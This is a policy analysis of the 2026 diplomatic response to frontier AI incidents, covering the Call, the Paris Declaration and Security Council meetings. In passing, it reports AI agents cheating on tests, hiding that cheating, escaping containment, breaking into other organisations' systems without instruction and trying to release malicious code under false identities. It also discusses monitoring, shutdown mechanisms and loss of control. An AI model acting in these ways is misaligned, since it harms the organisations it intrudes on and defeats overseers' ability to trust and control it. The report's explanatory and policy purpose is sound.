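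Støre compared the idea with nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or a weapon. He credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, with making the world safer. The comparison explains the ambition but also shows how much is missing. IAEA inspectors work under agreements in which states accept inspection, and they check physical things such as quantities of uranium. The Call says only that the new institution should "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or merely publishing advice on how to test a model.

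A model's capabilities are harder to measure than a quantity of uranium. OpenAI's agents cheated on the hacking test they were taking, so their scores would have overstated what they could do. The developer will usually be the first to know that a model has crossed a threshold. Unless companies have a duty to report this, the institution might not find out until the developer announces it publicly.

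When NTB asked who would take the matter forward, Støre declined to say. He said it might happen within the UN or more regionally, and that time would tell.

### Why reports give 20, 21 or 22 countries

The first list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names on it because both Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and a president, prime minister or chancellor signed for the rest.

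Stubb's office added to the confusion by announcing 22 leaders from 20 countries and then including the Commission in the list. When the Dutch government published the Call on 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Removing the Commission from the 22 names leaves 21, but Finland appears twice. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has 21 in its headline and 22 in its web address. The leaders left the Call open for others to join, and some did within days, reportedly including France and Austria, so higher totals reported later may also be correct.

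Eleven of the Call's first twenty countries are in Europe, not counting Türkiye, and none is in Latin America. Brazil and South Korea are absent, although Presidents Lula and Lee spoke at length about AI that week. The Call is still difficult to dismiss as a European project because Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states joined it. Their presence may also be why the leaders wrote that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

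### What the Commission's signature means

Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Her signature didn't commit the EU's 27 member states, of which only eight were on the first list. But the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, so she has more direct power over their developers than most other signatories have.

Five days earlier, on 16 September, she had warned in her annual State of the Union address in Strasbourg that advanced models could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale and that self-improving models were a growing danger. She also said that Europe could profit most from AI without building the frontier models itself. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential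 to the continent's independence.

The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) makes one main proposal on frontier AI, which is to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It also promises continued work on model evaluation, verification and early warning with like-minded partners, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It gives no date for the meeting and doesn't name the companies that would attend.

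"Pace the frontier" is Amodei's phrase, and von der Leyen openly relied on the industry's authority. She said that if the people developing the technology are clear that it is time to slow down, "then we should be too". This argument has some force, because companies seldom ask for limits on their own products. But the companies also have commercial reasons to want coordination and an antitrust exemption, and a regulator that takes its policy from them has less standing to refuse them.

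Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen gave a speech about guardrails when her Commission had been loosening its digital rules with the industry's help. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, was more favourable and thought her unusually direct, but he wanted clear red lines and to know what Europe would do if a developer couldn't show that a system would remain under human control.

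Uuk's question is the hardest for the Commission, and signing the Call didn't answer it. Von der Leyen had offered in Strasbourg to support what the industry was doing, but in the Call she joined a demand for mandatory tests and access for outsiders. The EU can hold both positions until a company refuses access, and then it will have to choose between them.

Later in the high-level week, António Costa, who chairs the European Council of EU leaders, told the General Assembly that "a few major global companies" could not be left to regulate the AI industry. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reported that he also wanted the UN to have a central role in setting global standards. This is close to the Call's demand on UN members, though he pointed to existing UN initiatives rather than a new institution. EU leaders were still weighing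 the industry's growth against its risks at a summit in Dublin in mid-November, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

### A call without the United States and China

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the twenty countries on 22 September. Britain seems to have stayed out more from rivalry than disagreement, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The US government opposes international control of AI in general, and its officials had argued that slowing down could give China an advantage. Coverage of the launch reported no reasons from China, India or Japan.

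The companies building the most capable models are American and Chinese. Twenty other governments can agree on tests, but they can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The day after the launch, The Hague Insider asked whether global rules could ever be truly effective without the United States and China.

Støre conceded much of this, including that turning the Call into actual measures depends heavily on China and the United States. He replied that new challenges are never easy but that "one cannot begin by giving up", and added that both countries also felt deep unease about AI's destructive potential. When NRK asked his digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes, he more or less accepted the criticism. He then said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had when frontier research is concentrated in a few companies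 in a few countries.

These replies give reasons to try, but they don't explain how the attempt would work. Støre offered one route. He said the G7, under French leadership, was working on how to take the matter further, and that the United States would be on board if the G7 agreed. That is true, but only because the United States is a member and could block an agreement. The G7 also doesn't include China.

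On 6 September, before the Call existed, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had argued that the United States was arriving at the same AI protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, whatever Washington's position. She was speaking at a summit where the American government argued the opposite (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If she is right, the absence of a federal signature matters less than it seems, because the companies will face similar duties at home. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and differing state laws would do little to create the common standards that the Call's signatories want.

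The signatories also have some power of their own. They can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, decide what their public services buy, and tell each other when something goes wrong. After Albanese complained publicly, OpenAI apologised and sent an executive to answer questions in parliament, even though its laboratories are outside Australia. The objection does hold for models that a company trains and uses only internally, which these governments cannot easily control. Both of the summer's intrusions involved such models.

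### The Paris Declaration

A partial answer came seven weeks later, on 9 November, when nine states and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security at a meeting that Stubb joined by video (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The Dutch government published the declaration the next day. According to the text, the Call is one of several earlier efforts that laid the groundwork (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

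The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list includes both OpenAI and the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

| Subject | The Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Mandatory testing before deployment; independent evaluators with sufficient access | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
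| Stopping a model | No demand | Developers install ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
| Common standards | Governments develop and coordinate them | Governments, researchers and developers build a common framework and publish non-sensitive test results |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting among companies and governments, including early warning signs |
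| Access across regions | Governments ensure access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation | Existing networks can help make test methods and results more accessible |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | No mention |

The companies accepted less on testing than the leaders had asked for in September, and the word "mandatory" is gone. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that wanted to keep evaluators out could rely on any of these qualifications. The signatories do commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment is only as demanding as the standards. It may require little of an American company while the US government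 resists new rules.

The Declaration improves on the Call where the Call was weakest. Developers promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, which is when the summer's incidents happened. Støre had described this ability to stop a model, but the Call left it out. Developers also need to notice in time that a model should be stopped, and OpenAI's failure to act on its own warning in May shows that they may not. Monitoring new capabilities as they emerge would help with this, and the companies recognise its importance.

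The provisions on incident reporting became broader and vaguer. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to include warning signs that precede serious harm. They also include reports from companies to governments, which the Call left out. But they make only a general commitment to share information. They recognise the value of the other steps, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", without committing to them. They also set no deadline that would have required OpenAI to email Canberra sooner.

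The Declaration includes some points that the Call does not. Governments undertake to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. They also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders. This is close to the remedy that Tucker and colleagues wanted. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a publicly downloadable model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They promise no particular action, and any would be difficult because a developer has no control over a copy on someone else's computer.

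The Declaration drops the international institution. It doesn't mention capability thresholds or convening states, and it mentions the UN only to recall the Security Council's September meeting. It mentions verification once, as an area where results are urgent. The Declaration doesn't explain why the institution was left out. Perhaps governments and companies wanted quick results and the institution would have taken years, or perhaps some of them wouldn't have signed if it had been included.

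Its list of signatories is also mixed. Only five of the Call's first twenty countries signed in Paris. Germany, Spain, Australia and the Commission did not, although their absence from the meeting isn't evidence that they disagree. Four of the G7's seven members signed, but the United States did not, so working through the G7 had not yet achieved what Støre hoped. Among companies, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter most, because both are leading frontier developers and signed even though the United States had not. No Chinese company signed, nor did Google, Meta or Musk's xAI, although Musk had supported Amodei in September.

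Norway has taken the regional path that Støre mentioned. Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen that frontier AI safety would be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). On 12 November he and his British counterpart signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), under which the two countries' AI institutes are to share what they know about testing and evaluating advanced systems. The statement creates no legal obligations. Its six areas of possible cooperation also include computing infrastructure and the joint development of military AI.

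## France brings frontier AI to the Security Council

France did not sign the Call at its launch, but it used its presidency of the UN Security Council that month to raise the same subject. On 23 September, two days after the launch, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired a Council meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Four invited speakers opened it: Yoshua Bengio of the UN's Scientific Panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Council members then gave statements.

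### How the meeting reached the agenda

Each member of the Council presides for a month, in the English alphabetical order of country names. The president draws up the programme of work, chairs the meetings and usually adds a few on themes it chooses. The French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, presented his programme at a press conference at the start of September. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, his three themes were terrorism, refugees and the use of AI to help resolve conflicts. The AI event was an informal dialogue, organised with Latvia, on uses such as monitoring ceasefires and countering disinformation. Bonnafont did not mention a meeting on frontier AI. He said that the Council traditionally gives the General Assembly priority during the high-level week.

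Within two weeks the plan had changed. On 15 September, Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) reported that the Council was likely to meet on AI the following week, with France leading the effort. Altman's participation became public that week. A French official named all four speakers on the eve of the meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). South Korea had planned its 2025 AI debate much further in advance. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, announced that debate on 29 August in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

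Barrot explained his reasons a month later in an article for the magazine Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that particularly serious accidents had happened over the summer, although the companies responsible had promised to secure their models better. One was the Hugging Face intrusion. In the others, several versions of Anthropic's Claude model, which were not supposed to have internet access, got into a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

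The Hugging Face intrusion can't fully explain the timing, since OpenAI had acknowledged it in July, well before Bonnafont presented his programme. The politics changed in the first half of September. Three days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, the press was expecting a Council meeting. France probably saw this change as an opportunity and acted on it.

A presidency that wants a themed meeting normally circulates a concept note, a short paper that explains the meeting's purpose and suggests questions for members to answer. The United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), a record of the last day of South Korea's debate, shows that South Korea wanted members to consider what the Council itself could do about AI's opportunities and risks. The presidency also proposes the speakers and the format. Members then adopt the agenda when the meeting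 opens, usually as a formality. In 2025 this took a few seconds, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). South Korea had placed its debate under "maintenance of international peace and security", a standing agenda item broad enough for almost any subject. If a member objects to an agenda, the Council can adopt it with nine votes, and no member can veto it.

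The president can't decide everything alone, however. Bonnafont wanted countries in crisis to speak before the Council's members, but some governments objected, and he told reporters that such a change needed consensus.

France chose a ministerial briefing, in which invited experts speak, Council members respond and governments are encouraged to send ministers. The main alternative was an open debate, in which any UN member can ask to speak. South Korea's open debate had run into a third day, and one that long would have been hard to fit into the high-level week at short notice. But a briefing normally leaves out countries without a Council seat, including Norway and Finland, the countries behind the Call.

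Barrot wrote that he had decided to *convoquer* the executives. The French verb can mean either "invite" or "summon". The Council's rules of procedure allow it only to invite people it thinks can supply useful information, and they are free to decline. Altman came in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

### No resolution or statement

Besides a resolution, a Council meeting can produce a presidential statement or a press statement. Both need the agreement of all fifteen members. The president reads a presidential statement out at a formal meeting and it enters the Council's official record, but it has less weight than a resolution. A press statement is less formal still. Many meetings, especially briefings, end without any text.

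The 23 September meeting was almost certainly one of them. Xinhua's Chinese-language report covers what all five permanent members said but mentions no resolution or statement of either kind. Two months later, UN News listed key facts for the Council's next debate on technology. The list noted that the Council had recognized in 2021 that technology could be a "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, but it included nothing from September.

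Another French meeting that month shows how difficult it would have been to agree on even a non-binding text about frontier AI. On 11 September the Council marked 25 years since the attacks of 2001, and members were due to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) page for that day says the negotiations were reportedly tense, partly over wording on new technology. All fifteen governments oppose terrorism, at least in principle, but they had no comparable agreement on frontier AI and much less time to reach one.

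Bonnafont had called the Council "above all, a place for action and decision making". By that standard the meeting achieved little, though it put the views of the main AI powers on record in front of the companies they would have to regulate. Barrot saw the meeting as the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". That word is too strong, because nothing obliges the Council to return to frontier AI, and each new president chooses its own themes.

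### Whether the meeting was the first of its kind

The Council had held three formal meetings on AI before this one.

| Date | President | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Formal meeting | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2024 | United States | Formal meeting | AI and international peace and security |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | Benefits and risks of AI, including its military use |
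| September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing | Risks of frontier AI |

Members had also discussed AI informally. In December 2023, for instance, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. Members hold these meetings outside the Council's official proceedings and adopt nothing at them.

The Center on International Cooperation describes the French meeting as the first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including a potential loss of human control. Earlier meetings were also described as firsts. In 2023 ThePrint published a report headlined *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, and in 2025 a delegate praised South Korea for the "first ever" high-level open debate on AI and international peace and security.

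The earlier meetings had also touched on loss of control. At the 2023 meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke that day, as did the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, who warned of human extinction. At the 2025 debate, according to United Nations coverage, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has likened it to a tiger cub that may one day kill its owner. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio among the speakers for that debate too.

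So the Center's claim is right only in its narrow form. The Council had heard warnings about losing control of AI since its first meeting on the subject, and an Anthropic executive had already addressed it. But earlier meetings covered topics ranging from peacekeeping to autonomous weapons, and speakers' warnings were about the future. The 2026 meeting was devoted to the dangers of the most capable models, and the Council could discuss incidents that had already happened.

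The French and British statements changed as well. In 2025 France's delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century" and stressed its use for peace and the common good. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and that resilience was the only way forward. A year later, according to Xinhua, Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Barrot wanted governments to influence how companies build AI, whereas Lammy's call for resilience was about preparing for what it may do.

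### France's argument for Council involvement

France had to explain why a body that deals mainly with wars should take up a commercial technology. The Center on International Cooperation's summary of its case can be set out in three steps:

1. AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.
2. Wider access to this expertise threatens international peace and security.
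3. The UN Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security, so AI falls within its remit.

The evidence that AI spreads dangerous expertise is strongest for hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, so a similar system without effective safeguards could presumably do the same for a person who asked. The evidence is less clear for biological and chemical weapons, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge. AI can help plan the work, but it doesn't remove these other obstacles. Still, even a modest increase in the number of people able to make such a weapon would matter, because a single successful attack could kill many people.

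To discuss frontier AI, Security Council members need only agree that it bears on international security, but to impose binding obligations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, they normally have to find that a threat to the peace exists. The Council has made that finding about dangers other than war, including the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 1540 and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014.

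Resolution 1540 helps France's case considerably, because the Council could ask governments to apply the resolution's rules on biological and chemical weapons to AI models that give detailed help with making such weapons. That would be a much smaller step than regulating AI in general. But it does not cover hacking, where the evidence about AI is strongest.

France's argument about expertise also doesn't quite match Barrot's reasons for calling the meeting. It concerns people who use AI to do harm, while Barrot wrote in his article about models acting outside the limits their designers had set, which he called "a very real threat". The summer's incidents were accidents at private companies, with no terrorist or hostile government behind them, and the Council has rarely treated industrial accidents as threats to peace. France may have led with misuse because it fits the Council's past work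 better.

The argument about accidents still has merit, and the Scientific Panel had already linked AI safety to collective security. An accidental intrusion could also do diplomatic damage. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's servers, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. That possibility falls more clearly within the Council's remit than ordinary product safety does.

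### Russia's objection and the veto

Russia accepted that AI carries risks and that people must keep control of it. According to Xinhua, its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and intergovernmental. The intergovernmental condition fits poorly with a meeting that four people from outside government had just opened. It would give companies and independent scientists a secondary role, although they know far more about the models than most governments do.

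The Russian position has some practical support. Only the American government can compel a laboratory in California to grant access, and national authorities would still have to enforce a Council resolution, as they do Resolution 1540. But national control does little for an affected country, such as Australia in the Medicare case.

The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council could therefore legally override the claim that AI controls are a national affair, but this is politically impossible because Russia could veto the resolution.

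Climate change is a discouraging precedent. The Council had been discussing climate and security for more than a decade by December 2021, when Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it.

The United States and China can also veto Council resolutions on AI. At the meeting, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any drift towards global governance, while China's ambassador called for international cooperation that balances development with security. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. China's support for cooperation doesn't mean it would accept binding limits on its own developers. France has long promoted restraint in the use of the veto.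 At his press conference, Bonnafont mentioned its joint initiative with Mexico, but that initiative concerns mass atrocities and would not cover AI.

Barrot compared AI with the atom, as Støre had done when he launched the Call. The UN's experience with atomic energy doesn't support high hopes for the Council. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an atomic energy commission that reported to the Security Council. The United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

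Governments later built the system that Støre admires largely outside the Council, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Agency can report violations to the Council, which has imposed sanctions on countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Council became useful once there were rules to enforce and inspectors to identify violators. Frontier AI has neither, so the comparison suggests that governments would first have to do much of the work of writing rules and setting up inspections outside the Council.

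### Britain and the elected members

Among the permanent members, Britain's position was closest to France's. Foreign Secretary Miliband said that governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents. In his view, countries will get the technology's enormous benefits only if regulation is in place. This is almost the opposite of the American position that rapid progress is no reason to pause.

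Miliband also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, where Prime Minister Burnham wants to broker a global agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, as well as India, Japan, Brazil and South Korea, four countries with large AI industries or ambitions that had no Council seat in 2026. G20 leaders normally issue declarations by consensus, so a single member could still block an agreement, as with a veto in the Council. The declarations are also not binding.

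The Council's ten elected members, which have no veto, received less attention than the permanent five. Three of them, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the Call two days before the meeting. Liberia's ambassador took a similar position, warning against hesitation. Including France and Britain, six members had publicly supported stronger action. A resolution needs nine votes, so supporters would have needed at least three more governments before a veto became an issue. They will also lose Denmark's vote when its term ends on 31 December.

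Elected members can still influence what the Council discusses, as South Korea did when it held the 2025 debate as an elected member. The presidency, which rotates alphabetically, passed to Greece in October, Latvia in November and Liberia in December, so two of the countries that had spoken up about frontier AI would hold it before the end of the year.

### The open debate of 24 November

The Council returned to AI on 24 November, during Latvia's presidency, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The theme was close to that of the informal dialogue France and Latvia had organised in early September, before that month's briefing on frontier AI. The debate was much broader than the briefing, covering drones, disinformation and AI-assisted targeting as well as the most capable models.

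António Guterres wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated his call for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also said that AI companies should be accountable, just as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are.

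But for this work he pointed to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, in which no country has a veto, rather than to the Council. He described a narrower "special duty" for the Council, to make sure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace. This division is sensible because all countries can take part in the Dialogue, but it leaves the Council to deal with rivalry between states and not with the safety of the models themselves.

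The three dangers that Guterres singled out also differed from those that had prompted the September meeting. He named the use of AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. The first included connecting AI to nuclear command systems, which he called "a recipe for catastrophe". All three concern how people use AI or compete over it. A race could make companies careless, but in Xinhua's account he did not list AI agents escaping their developers' control as a separate danger.

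The debate came a week after around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) page for 24 November. Guterres repeated his call for those talks. Neither Global Issues nor Xinhua reports a Council decision at the end of the debate.

The more lasting development may be the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met six days earlier, on 18 November. Unlike a single meeting, such a group can brief members regularly and keep them discussing a subject when the presidency changes hands. But it can't adopt decisions for the Council, and its title doesn't require it to discuss frontier AI. Council members set up a similar informal group on climate and security in 2020, the year before Russia vetoed the climate resolution.

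## What the four speakers from science and industry asked for

Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue addressed the Council in that order. All four thought AI's rapid development brings risks and regulatory problems, as Xinhua's Chinese-language report noted, but they wanted rather different responses from governments. They also have different interests. Altman and Amodei run companies that build frontier models, Delangue runs one that distributes other people's models, and Bengio is an academic scientist.

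### Bengio: licences and a common definition of an incident

Bengio began by telling the ambassadors that over the summer AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said they "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

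He asked for cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He had named the same three threats a year earlier, at the debate summarised in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In 2026 he could support his warning about loss of control with evidence from real systems.

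Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting incidents. Each company now decides for itself what counts. Besides the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. If the two companies count incidents differently, nobody can tell whose models behave worse. A definition would have to settle whether an intrusion that does no damage is an incident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses, and a similar rule for AI would have covered the Medicare case.

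For such a mechanism to work, governments would have to name an office to receive reports and require companies to submit them. They would also have to share the reports with other countries even when doing so embarrasses a national champion, which is probably the hardest part.

He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. Under licensing, a developer must satisfy an authority that its system is safe before going ahead, as a drug company does with a new medicine, whereas under most other rules the regulator has to show that something is wrong. Governments would need staff who can judge the evidence and the legal power to refuse. They would also have to decide whether a licence covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Call's demand for testing had left unclear.

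Finally, Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Developers now mostly train a capable agent and then add filters and monitoring to restrain it. A system that is safe by design would have no dangerous goals to restrain. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on such AI, but nobody has yet shown that AI designed this way can match ordinary frontier models. States could help mainly by paying for the research and sharing the results.

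He rejected the companies' explanation that competition prevents them from slowing down. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that companies claiming they would slow down if they could are able to do so. OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August partly supports him, but a pause of a few weeks by one company is easier than a long one that rivals may not join. Licensing would partly solve this problem because it would delay every developer in a country at once.

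### Altman: evidence before building

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build AI systems unless they can provide strong evidence that the systems can be aligned (made to pursue the goals their developers intend), monitored and kept safe. This condition applies earlier than the pre-deployment testing that twenty countries demanded in their Call, so it would also cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI would not have met the condition in July, when it tested its agents without the automated monitoring it used elsewhere.

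The nuclear industry has a similar practice. A plant's operator writes a "safety case", an argument with supporting evidence that the plant is safe enough to run, and a regulator reviews it. This would be harder for an AI developer, which can't test a model before it exists. The developer would have to rely on tests of earlier models and on proof that its monitoring catches bad behaviour, then update the evidence as the new model gains abilities during training.

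Altman's rule also depends on who judges the evidence. It is close to Bengio's licence if a government does, but a promise about the company's own conduct if the company does. In July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. All three plans included independent testing, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). An independent tester could at least contradict the developer, but would need a government's backing to stop it.

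Altman's other requests were for faster communication and for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The same model can score very differently depending on how many attempts it gets and which tools it may use, so governments need to agree on how to measure capability before they set a threshold for it. The government institutes that test AI could write these standards if developers let them run the tests.

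He also urged fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. National cybersecurity teams already exchange warnings in roughly this way. Each country names a contact, and members agree on who may pass a warning on, so that a power company, for example, can fix a weakness before attackers learn of it.

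In the Medicare case, a secure channel with a named contact would have kept OpenAI's email from sitting unread in a public mailbox. But it wouldn't have made OpenAI write sooner, and only a legal deadline would reliably do that.

Reuters quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said that governments accountable to their people must shape them, and that rival countries have cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. He also set out three principles, which are so general that almost any company or government would probably claim to follow them: people must stay at the centre of decisions about AI, its benefits should be "by people and for people", and it should help individuals realise their potential.

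### Amodei: agreements that every country can support

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had warned of a serious risk that, over a few years, someone among millions of people would carry out a major biological attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He didn't expect attacks as soon as AI made them widely possible.

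A ban on AI-made biological weapons should attract wide support, but by itself it would change little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits countries from developing such weapons by any means. A new agreement would add to the Convention if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help create these weapons and block that ability. It could also share the Convention's weakness, which is that it has no inspectors. Talks on a system for checking compliance with the Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

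Amodei wanted systems that let states assess what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments. This is difficult because a developer will not hand its model to a rival country, which could copy it. Inspectors could instead run agreed tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. They would still need to know that they had tested the real model and that the company had no better one elsewhere. States would also have to admit inspectors, agree on the tests and accept unwelcome results.

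He also asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify countries of AI incidents "significant to global security", in Xinhua's wording. That system would cover fewer kinds of incidents than Bengio and Altman wanted. It would probably include an attack on a power grid but might leave out an agent that opened some files on a health statistics portal.

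Amodei also expressed the most urgency of the four speakers. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at Anthropic. If this continues for another year or two, he said, AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a system that does the work of a great many top experts at once. In his view, the Council should deal with the risks because they are too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries. Agreements on verification usually take much longer than two years to negotiate, which may be another reason he suggested starting with something narrow.

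He said Anthropic tests every model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, publishes its risk reports, and will slow down as much as necessary to make each model it releases safe. The promise to slow down is about releases, but the four cases Anthropic had reported all happened during tests.

### Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body

Anthropic had been asking for international control for some months. In June, Goldstein wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company was urging its rivals towards "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control". In arms control, rivals accept limits because each can check that the others accept them too. Goldstein thought the effort might be imperative but would be difficult.

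The company later proposed a global AI body, and Hallas thought the institution that the Call's signatories wanted to explore resembled it. The two proposals are similar because they respond to the same problem: no government can safely restrain its own developers unless it can check on everyone else's. Amodei asked the Council for common tests, verification and notice of serious incidents, which would also be most of such a body's work.

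The proposals may differ on who would be in charge. The Call addressed all UN members. The plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published in July all proposed a body led by the United States, but differed on Washington's role. American leadership makes some sense because most of the leading laboratories are American, and a body without authority over them would be useless. But China would have little reason to open its laboratories to inspectors who answered to its main rival, and the American government did not want any global body.

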